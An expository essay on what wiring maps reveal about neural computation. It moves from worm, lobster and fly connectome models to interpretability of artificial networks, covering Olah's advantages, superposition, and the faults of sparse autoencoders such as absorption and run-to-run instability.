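Biologists have worked longest with the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They published a nearly complete map in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the map had a major gap in the nerve cord, and that earlier attempts to fill it assumed, without justification, that several traced neurons were representative of others.

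The wiring diagram helped early on by narrowing the search for the neurons that make the worm retreat from a touch. Martin Chalfie and his colleagues followed the connections from the touch-sensitive neurons to find candidates, then killed these with a laser to see which ones the worm needed to retreat. Besides the wiring diagram, they needed a well-defined behaviour and a way to destroy single cells.

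Predicting how signals travel through the worm's whole head is a harder test. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They switched on one neuron at a time for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded which others responded over the next 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Wang and Kording ran much the same experiment on the chip when they changed one transistor and watched the rest.

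Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed a strict statistical test for a reliable influence. Pairs with a direct connection were more likely to pass than pairs several steps apart, so the wiring mattered. But in a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, the researchers showed that stimulating the first neuron had no reliable effect on the second.

Signals can also reach a neuron by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues built a simulation that included them. They took the number of synapses from the connectome, estimated from gene expression whether each connection excites or inhibits, and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, though, the simulation's R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

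The missing signs and strengths accounted for part of the poor fit. When the researchers let a computer choose the best sign and strength for every connection in the map, without adding new connections, the fit improved but remained poor. They therefore looked for signals that bypass the wiring. A neuron can release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a suitable receptor. In 18 mutant worms defective in this kind of release, the measurements agreed somewhat better with the anatomy.

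The effect is clearest in a neuron called RID. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect URX, ADL and AWB neurons. In normal worms all three types responded strongly, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that may communicate entirely outside the wiring.

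The recordings came from immobilised worms of a strain whose added genes slow crawling to about a fifth of the usual speed or less. Some of the simulation's assumptions may also be wrong, which would make the anatomy look less informative than it is. But the RID result doesn't depend on the simulation, and neither does the finding that some directly connected pairs showed no measurable influence. In a later study from the same laboratory, described in The Transmitter, the neurons with the most anatomical connections were mostly not the ones with the most functional connections.

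The influences that Randi and colleagues measured predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring did. But a table of 23,433 influences does not explain how the worm decides to turn round. An investigator would still have to work out what the signals are for.

### One rhythm from many settings

Biologists know the connections, cells and output of a much smaller circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker group fires first, then a neuron called LP, then the PY neurons. All the chemical synapses between the groups are inhibitory, and the later groups fire as they rebound from the pacemaker's inhibition.

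Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of such a circuit. They reduced it to three model neurons, one for each group, and seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different electrical properties. The four synapses onto the pacemaker and LP could take five strengths, from none to very strong, and the three onto PY could take six. That gives

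5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits,

and they simulated every one.

About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept a circuit only if all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of all those simulated. They included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum.

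Biologists call it degeneracy when different parts, or different settings of the same parts, produce the same behaviour. Prinz and colleagues picked one fast circuit and found 534 others within 10 per cent of it on all 15 measurements. Even among these, most of the synapses varied over their full range. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced completely different outputs, including some in which a neuron never fired.

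A biologist could therefore not infer much about a lobster's rhythm from the strength of one synapse, or vice versa. Averaging the strengths over many lobsters might be even more misleading. Suppose a rhythm requires two synapses whose strengths multiply to 4. A lobster with strengths of 1 and 4 has a working circuit, as does one with 4 and 1. But their average strengths are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a circuit with those strengths would fail.

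Only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits had a synapse from LP to PY stronger than 3 nanosiemens, a low value on a scale that ran to 100. This synapse is also weak in real animals. The pacemaker's own period largely determined the period of the whole rhythm. So a simple general statement about the circuit can hold across hundreds of thousands of different settings, though no single setting would reveal it.

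A simulation can show that very different circuits would work, but not that lobsters have them. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to dispute the inference from simulated circuits to real ones. Prinz and colleagues did cite experiments in which the electrical properties of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. They also accepted that a real circuit has to keep working under many chemical modulators, which could rule out some of their 452,516 solutions.

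Later models have found similar variety. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range across simplified circuits whose bursts came in the same order and with similar timing. A neural system can still be very sensitive to some changes in its parameters while being robust to others, as *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* notes in its study of a 31-parameter model of the crab circuit.

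### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The connectome of the adult fruit fly's central brain, published in 2024, contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a working simulation with few additions, which is surprising given the results from the worm and the lobster.

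Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back there after any disturbance. If inputs push the voltage up to −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage resets. The spike then raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron downstream, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction of the change depends on the neurotransmitter, the chemical the spiking neuron releases, which another program had predicted from the microscope images.

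Most of the constants came from earlier experiments and models. The researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. Because this effect builds up slowly and leaks away, the equations imply that a lone spike would have to arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Several spikes in quick succession could make it fire through fewer synapses.

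The main test was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it eats. The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and observed the response of MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. They also activated and silenced other neurons one at a time to see which could make MN9 fire and which were necessary for it to fire. They then compared the results with existing and new experiments on flies.

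| Prediction about the fly | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten known feeding cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of these types makes MN9 fire | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing each of five types that feeding requires cuts MN9's firing by over 20% | 3 of 5 |
| Activating a cell type does or doesn't extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing a cell type reduces the response to water | 5 of 6 |
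| Silencing a cell type doesn't reduce the response to water | 4 of 5 |

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. More than half of the predictions came from the set of 106 cell types, only 14 of which made flies extend the proboscis. Always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87 per cent. The model was right for 95 per cent and found ten of the 14, which is a real improvement but less impressive than the overall figure suggests. On the remaining predictions, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

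Some of the model's successes were not obvious beforehand. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to food with a little salt. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. When researchers used light to activate the same neurons in live flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still responded to strong sugar water.

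The model also did well on grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae after something touches them. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would activate it, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Someone comparing only the synapse counts would probably have expected both groups to do so. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody has tested this in a fly.

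The model's failures are just as informative. A neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend in flies, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a second inhibitory neuron, which frees the neurons that the second one normally suppresses. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so there was no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the simulation. When the researchers blocked a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, flies behaved much as if Usnea had been silent. The model includes no neuropeptides, so it also lacks the kind of signalling that RID uses.

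Shiu and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the real wiring by shuffling the connection strengths at random. Sugar then activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real map. But a complete shuffle is a weak control. A stricter one would have kept some general properties, such as each neuron's total input, and changed only which neurons connect to which.

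The two models faced very different tests, which may help explain why a crude model did so well in the fly when a comparable one did so badly in the worm. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response for thousands of pairs of neurons, most of which don't belong to any known pathway. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about pathways that lead from identified sensory neurons to identified outputs. Shiu and colleagues also suspect that their model would work poorly for circuits with a lot of neuropeptide signalling. Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling by diffusion may suit the worm particularly well because the animal is so small.

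Shiu and colleagues could use their simulation to study feeding only because they already knew which neurons taste sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. Earlier researchers had identified these cells through experiments and anatomical comparison. The model is therefore good evidence that researchers can use wiring to work out the middle of a pathway once they know its ends, but much weaker evidence that they could discover feeding behaviour from an unlabelled map.

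### Adding a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added an assumption about what the circuit is for to the wiring diagram. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion as a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns, with 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed which neurons connect to which and, for any given pair of types, the relative strengths of the connections between them.

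The researchers did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of one synapse between each pair of types. They assumed that neurons of the same type share these values, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They then trained the model to estimate how each part of the picture moves in video clips, adjusting these numbers as one would an artificial network's weights. A small second network translated the neurons' activity into an estimate, but it received activity from only one moment at a time and so could not detect motion by itself. The researchers did not train the model on recordings from flies.

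They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten best models with 26 earlier experimental studies. Some cells in the visual system respond more to light turning on, and others to light turning off. For all 32 cell types with a known preference, the median prediction of the ten models was correct. T4 and T5, the cells known for responding to movement in particular directions, also did so in the models, while the cells that provide their input did not.

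Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see what had produced these results. When they replaced the trained values with random ones, the real wiring was still enough to predict the preferences for light or dark, but not direction selectivity. Networks trained on the task with only a coarse map of which cell types connect also did poorly. So the wiring and its signs explain most of the model's success in predicting light or dark preferences, while predicting direction selectivity required both a detailed map and training on the task.

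The researchers chose the task using knowledge that did not come from the wiring. Decades of research on how flies see motion had shown what this part of the brain does. The researchers also knew most of the right answers before they built the model, whereas Shiu and colleagues ran several of their experiments after the simulation. Some of the model's predictions go beyond what was known. For example, it suggests that cells called TmY3 belong to a second motion-detection pathway, separate from T4 and T5.

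Training on the task did not lead to a single answer either. In the real fly, the subtype T4c prefers upward movement. It did so in some of the 50 models, but it preferred downward movement in others and had no preference in a third group. The average errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error with the direction reversed was less than half a per cent higher than with the correct one. As with the lobster's rhythm, systems that worked differently inside produced similarly good results overall.

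### What a few recordings can settle

In the fly models, measuring one cell type was enough to choose between these alternatives. If a researcher keeps only the models in which T4c prefers upward movement, two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, also have the correct preferences for light and dark. In the models where T4c prefers the opposite direction, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped preferences.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of when a connectome can be used to predict neural activity. An artificial "teacher" network stands in for the brain. They train a "student" network, which has the same connections but unknown neuron and synapse properties, to reproduce the teacher's activity. A longer account of the theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, concludes that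 the wiring is often not enough to determine the activity, even for a network that performs a specific task. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the student then predicts the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The same recordings are not enough without the connectome.

Two neurons are enough to see why. Suppose that X and Y both receive a constant input of 1 and inhibit each other through ten synapses in each direction, and that each synapse has strength s. Their activities settle where

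x = max(0, 1 − 10s·y) and y = max(0, 1 − 10s·x).

If s is 0.05, both neurons settle at 2/3. If s is 0.2, an even balance is unstable. Whichever neuron gets slightly ahead rises to 1 and silences the other, so the pair stores a record of which one was ahead. Only the second circuit has this memory, although both have the same connectome, with ten synapses in each direction.

If these are the only two possible strengths, recording X alone is enough to determine both the strength and Y's value. If X is at 2/3, the synapses are weak and Y is also at 2/3. If X is at 1 or 0, the synapses are strong and Y has the opposite value. Someone with the recording of X but no wiring diagram would know nothing about Y.

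The theory gives a good reason to combine maps with recordings. But it assumes that the student follows the same kind of equations as the teacher and that signals can travel by the same routes in both. In a worm, neuropeptides carry signals by routes the map leaves out, so a model selected using a few recordings might fit for the wrong reasons.

Sparse wiring also makes it easier to predict neurons' responses from a map. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treating each one as a brain to be mapped and simulated. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed and their strengths were unknown, the typical correlation between a real and a simulated neuron's responses was 0.85. With 80 per cent, it fell to 0.38. When the researchers also had noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring.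 Brains have sparse wiring, so a good map may be more useful for understanding a brain than for understanding an artificial network with densely connected layers, though the artificial network's weights are already known.

### Larger maps and simulated brains

In 2025 two groups released connectomes that cover an adult fly's nerve cord as well as its brain. Shiu and colleagues had chosen to study feeding partly because the whole pathway from taste to muscle control lies within the brain. The new maps should allow similar tests of behaviours that also involve the nerve cord, such as walking. Also in 2025, the MICrONS project published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, together with recordings of its activity.

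*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* describes artificial networks based on nearly 12,000 neurons from the mouse data, which did better than unconstrained networks on decision-making tasks. This is a result about how to start training a network, which is different from predicting what the mouse's neurons do. Such comparisons also need controls, because a network can gain an advantage from its starting weights or the number of connections each unit has, whatever the exact wiring.

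The review *Connectomes* says that neuroscience would gain immensely from a simulated brain on which researchers could run quick, reliable experiments. It describes existing simulations as copies of the wiring that run under assumed dynamics in a single state. A claim to have simulated a whole fly brain can therefore be true in that the simulation includes every neuron in the map, even though it leaves out hunger, learning and neuropeptides.

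According to the review, spiking models like Shiu and colleagues' are suitable for predictions about populations of neurons rather than single cells. That seems slightly too strict, since their model was often right about individual cell types in feeding and grooming, but those tests covered only two behaviours and a small fraction of the brain. Lappalainen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that scientists could now contemplate models of a whole fly, brain and body together, and that projects to map a whole mouse brain were under discussion. A successful prediction of proboscis movements is not evidence that these plans will work.

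### Does the task have to come first?

Like Marr, John Krakauer and his colleagues wanted neuroscientists to start from the task. They argued for this in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), when new tools had made it easy to switch neurons on and off. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, summarises their proposal as saying that neuroscientists must analyse behaviour thoroughly before they study neural systems. Parada and Rossi (2018), in *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?*, note that a sceptic might find many of the ideas old, but add that not all brain scientists put them into practice.

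The argument depends on the kind of ambiguity seen in the lobster and fly models. Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and one mechanism can serve many behaviours. If silencing a neuron stops an animal from feeding, the neuron might detect food, register hunger or move the mouth. To design an experiment that distinguishes these possibilities, an experimenter needs some idea of the steps involved in feeding.

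The fly's sense of direction is probably the best example of this approach working. An animal has to know which way it is facing even when it can't see any landmarks. Biologists had found neurons in rats that each fire when the head points in a particular direction. In the mid-1990s, theorists asked how a group of such neurons could store a heading and update it as the animal turns.

They proposed a ring. Imagine the neurons arranged in a circle according to the direction each one prefers. Every neuron excites those with similar preferences and inhibits those with very different ones. A common way to write the influence between two neurons whose preferred directions differ by an angle Δ is

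w(Δ) = −J₀ + J₁ cos Δ,

where J₀ sets the general inhibition and J₁ the extra support for neighbours. If J₁ is large enough, activity can't remain evenly spread around the ring. A slight excess in one place grows and suppresses the rest, until a single bump of activity is left. Because w depends only on the difference between the two directions, the bump is equally stable anywhere on the ring, and its position can represent any heading.

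To update the heading, the theory adds two sets of neurons, one active when the animal turns left and the other when it turns right. Each set's connections are offset slightly to one side, so its activity pushes the bump around the ring. Experimenters could therefore test the theory's predictions that there is only one bump, that it survives in darkness and moves when the animal turns, and that the circuit contains offset connections.

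In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in the fly. They imaged neurons in a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain while the fly walked on a ball. A single bump of activity moved around the structure as the fly turned, and it remained in the dark. In later experiments, researchers used light to create a bump in a new place, and the old one disappeared. Others traced the neurons with offset connections and showed that they shift the bump.

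The theory doesn't require the neurons to lie in a physical ring, and in rats they don't. With the theory, researchers had a short list of things to look for among thousands of connections. The wiring then became strong evidence for the theory, because a circuit without the offset connections would have counted against it. Shiu and colleagues mention that a spiking model similar to theirs also reproduces the ring's activity.

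Even in this circuit, a map of synapses leaves something out. Randi and colleagues cite it as a case in which experience changes the connections, and the map doesn't record those changes. The ring is also a favourable example, since storing a direction is a well-defined problem with a neat mathematical solution. Theorists have proposed many other elegant circuits that nobody has found in a brain.

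György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who studies memory and brain rhythms, argues in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020) that neuroscientists base their hypotheses on terms inherited from everyday psychology, such as "memory", and then look for a part of the brain to match each one. These terms often serve as both the thing to explain and the explanation, as when people say that we remember because we have memory. The brain may not be divided along those lines. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* replies to Buzsáki and rejects the idea that research should begin with the physical parts.

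Froemke suggests that adaptable animals such as rodents and humans may have no definable "natural behaviour" for researchers to analyse first, and that it may be better to measure outcomes that affect whether the animal survives and reproduces. Researchers still need a hypothesis about the task, but a wrong or vague one could lead them to look for circuits that don't exist.

Anatomy and perturbation can also suggest what the task is. For example, activating the Ir94e neurons in a simulation changed the researchers' view of what these neurons do. On a larger scale, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* searches the fly's wiring for groups of neurons that would sustain their own activity and have little effect on others, which is close to what Simon meant by near-decomposability. Such groups would be natural places to look for a function. Only experiments on a living fly's neurons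 can settle whether the groups behave this independently.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used only the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that six little-studied cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and that they respond to the local orientation of what the fly sees. He worked out from the cells' connections which patterns of light should excite them, and offered the predictions for others to test. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) used a connectome to predict which visual features reach the fly's navigation system.

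If experiments confirm Seung's prediction, he will have inferred the cells' function from a wiring map before anyone recorded from them. But he could recognise an orientation detector in the wiring because physiologists had studied such cells in mammals for decades. Similarly, the hobbyists who decoded the 6502 chip could spot an inverter on the silicon because they already knew about inverters. Neither case shows how to recognise a computation that nobody had thought of before.

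## Are artificial networks easier to take apart than brains?

The researchers who simulated the fly's brain had to estimate what its wiring diagram left out, such as the strength of each synapse. Someone studying a trained artificial network doesn't have to estimate connection strengths, because the file that stores the network contains every connection and its exact weight. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was struck by how much easier his job seemed than a neuroscientist's, and his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages of studying artificial networks. Some of these advantages are weaker for today's large language models than for his main example, a 2014 image classifier called InceptionV1.

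### Olah's six advantages

A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time and with noise. Olah could record every unit of a network on millions of images, then return to the same units later and find them unchanged. The same is possible with language models. Neuroscientists have narrowed the gap, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) mentions a recording of up to a million neurons at once in mice. But even with an artificial network, nobody can record the responses to every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

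The second advantage Olah gives is that researchers have the weights as well as the wiring. An artificial network also has no counterpart to the neuropeptides that carry signals outside the worm's wiring. Olah wrote that a patient researcher can read algorithms directly off the weights. Doing so is harder in a transformer than in InceptionV1, because attention recalculates for each text how strongly one token affects another. The weights contain the rule for calculating these links but not the links themselves. Some researchers avoid this problem by recording the attention on one text and holding it fixed while they trace the rest of the computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the resulting explanation leaves the attention itself unexplained.

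The third advantage, weight-tying, has weakened the most. InceptionV1 applies the same detectors at every position in an image, so a unit that responds to a curve in one corner has identical copies everywhere else. Olah estimated that this often cuts the number of different units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. He counted about 1,000 in InceptionV1, against about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because it counts each of the network's detectors once but every neuron in V1 separately, although V1 also repeats similar cells across the field of view. Lappalainen and colleagues relied on this kind of repetition in the fly when they assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties.

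A transformer also reuses its weights, applying the same units to every token, but it still has a very large number of different units. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers with 49,152 units each, or about 4.7 million in total, not counting attention. At ten minutes per unit, one person would need about a month of working days to look at 1,000 units, and almost 400 working years to look at all of GPT-3's.

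The fourth advantage is that a program can generate images that help show what a unit in an image network detects. Researchers don't know all the possibilities in advance, a problem Olah considered one of the hardest. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, or fur that parts in a particular way. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. If only an eye appears, the unit probably detects eyes rather than whole heads. Olah warned that the picture also depends on the constraints researchers impose on the image.

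Adjusting an input gradually to find what a unit responds to is harder with text than with images. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make a similarly small change to a token such as "dog". It can adjust the list of numbers that represents the token, but the new list generally won't match any real token. Researchers therefore often collect existing passages that produce a strong response and ask a person or another language model what they have in common. But the passages may share several properties, which leaves it unclear which one the unit detects.

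The fifth advantage, free intervention, has held up much better. Olah's examples included an image generator that stopped drawing trees or windows when researchers turned off certain units, and a game-playing program that they made unable to see one kind of enemy without damaging its other skills. Researchers can intervene just as freely on language models. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude in which it had increased the activity related to the Golden Gate Bridge. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference, reports that this version steered every conversation back to the bridge, whatever the user asked. Interventions still need careful interpretation, as with the patched adder that returned −1.

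Finally, Olah and his colleagues could all study the same units in InceptionV1, such as 4c:447, which they identified as a car detector. Neuroscientists soon lose access to any particular neuron, and no other animal has the same one. With language models, outside researchers have this advantage only when the developer releases the weights, as Meta does for Llama and Google does for Gemma. They can't examine the internals of the leading commercial models, which developers replace within months.

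Jonas and Kording had nearly all of these advantages with the 6502, except for a way to optimise the inputs and anything like weight-tying on the scale of an image network. Their analyses still didn't recover the chip's organisation. With good access, a researcher can test a guess in minutes, but still has to come up with it. In a trained network, it may not even be clear which parts the guess should be about.

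### Why a single unit is often the wrong part

Some units in image networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Such units seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many units respond to several unrelated things. Their explanation begins with features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or the presence of French text. Each feature has a direction in the joint activity of many units. The activity at any moment is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

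If a network has at least as many units as features, it can give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others, so the next layer can read each one without interference from the others. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has units, so their directions have to overlap.

The smallest interesting case has two units and three features, A, B and C. For simplicity, let the units' activity be negative as well as positive. The three directions are 120 degrees apart:

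a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. For two directions of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 for directions 120° apart. When only A is present, the reading for A is therefore 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Replacing negative readings with zero removes it, as long as only one feature is present.

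| Features present | Activity of the two units | Readings for A, B, C | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present it recovers nothing. The arrangement is tolerable only if the features rarely occur together. If they occur independently and each is present 1 per cent of the time, two or more coincide in about 1 per cent of the cases where any is present. If each is present half the time, that share rises to 57 per cent.

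A researcher who treated the first unit as a component would find that it responds to all three features. Silencing it would erase A and reduce B and C from 1 to 0.75. These results would be correct, but the researcher wouldn't learn from them that the network stores three separate features.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then reproduce them. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, arranged in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

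Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere by +0.31. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls positive interference the harmful kind, because it can make an absent feature seem present. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference only if the network first subtracts a constant from every reading, which also weakens the correct readings.

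A large network has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, because the number that fit into a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model, typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, positive or negative.

Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of what they found in toy models applies to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They cite work in which units responded to mixtures of features even though the network had enough units for each feature to have its own. They also report good evidence that some features don't lie along a single direction. Superposition is therefore a plausible reason single units are hard to interpret, but perhaps not the only one.

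### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features in this way, a researcher who sees only the units' activity has to work out the hidden directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It calculates a long list of feature strengths, z, and rebuilds the activity from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

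ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalizes the total strength of the features in use, and the researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ. Counting the features in use would be a more direct penalty, but the count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so the training program could not use it to work out how to adjust the strengths. Researchers usually also fix each direction's length at 1, because otherwise the program could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A common variant called TopK has no such penalty and keeps only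 the k largest strengths.

In the triangle example, a dictionary containing a, b and c can describe B with a single strength of 1, at a penalty of λ. A dictionary containing the positive and negative directions of each unit's axis can also rebuild the same activity exactly, but it needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, at a penalty of 1.37λ. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the three features rather than the units' axes.

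The same arithmetic can also lead training to miss the features. If A and B often occur together, a fourth direction at (0.5, 0.87) can describe the pair with one strength of 1 instead of two. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with an entry for "red triangle" instead of separate entries for "red" and "triangle".

Absorption is a related fault that can occur when one concept is a specific case of another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An accurate description would use two entries, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But if the direction for "short" already includes the direction for "starts with S", one entry is enough. The "starts with S" entry then responds to many S words but not to "short". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof that this lowers the loss when the specific feature occurs only together with the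 general one. A researcher who uses the general entry as a detector will miss cases, and training for longer is unlikely to help.

In a larger dictionary, a general entry may also split into specific ones. *Tree SAE* describes entries for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" with no entry for punctuation marks as a whole. Splitting can be useful, as when an entry for "bank" splits into one for river banks and one for investment banks.

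Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when the opposite happens and specific concepts disappear into a general one, which they also call absorption. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present, and each differs from the general "fruit" direction by an amount α, at right angles to the others. If every entry in use costs λ, separate entries for all the kinds cost kλ. A single "fruit" entry costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The single entry is cheaper when

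λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For three kinds of fruit and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the changeover to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings Zhang and colleagues tested. So whether a dictionary contains apples and pears or only fruit can depend on a number the researcher picked.

*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to penalising each input separately, without requiring the dictionary to treat related inputs consistently. It reports that adding this requirement greatly reduces both faults without making the reconstructed activity less accurate. Even if other researchers confirm this result, it would not establish which dictionary is the right one.

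The random numbers that start a sparse autoencoder's training also affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed just these numbers between runs on part of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Different runs shared only 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000 features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature from one run had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the others. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so their figures are not directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues also counted two features as counterparts if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, which is far closer than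 chance but still a fairly loose match, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees.

Most features in GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activity and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about word fragments or punctuation. So the runs differ mostly in their less important features, which is somewhat reassuring.

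The unstable directions also covered much the same region of the activity space in every run. Different sets of directions can describe the same region, just as a surveyor can give any position in a flat field in terms of north and east or of north-east and north-west. If the activity fills a region evenly, none of these sets describes it better than the others. But by one measure the region had about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole space, so some overlap between runs was inevitable.

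Gerasimov and colleagues then built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activity nearly as well as ordinary ones did. Selecting recurring features makes a dictionary more reproducible, but a stable feature can still be misleading. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so the same gap in the "starts with S" feature could appear every time.

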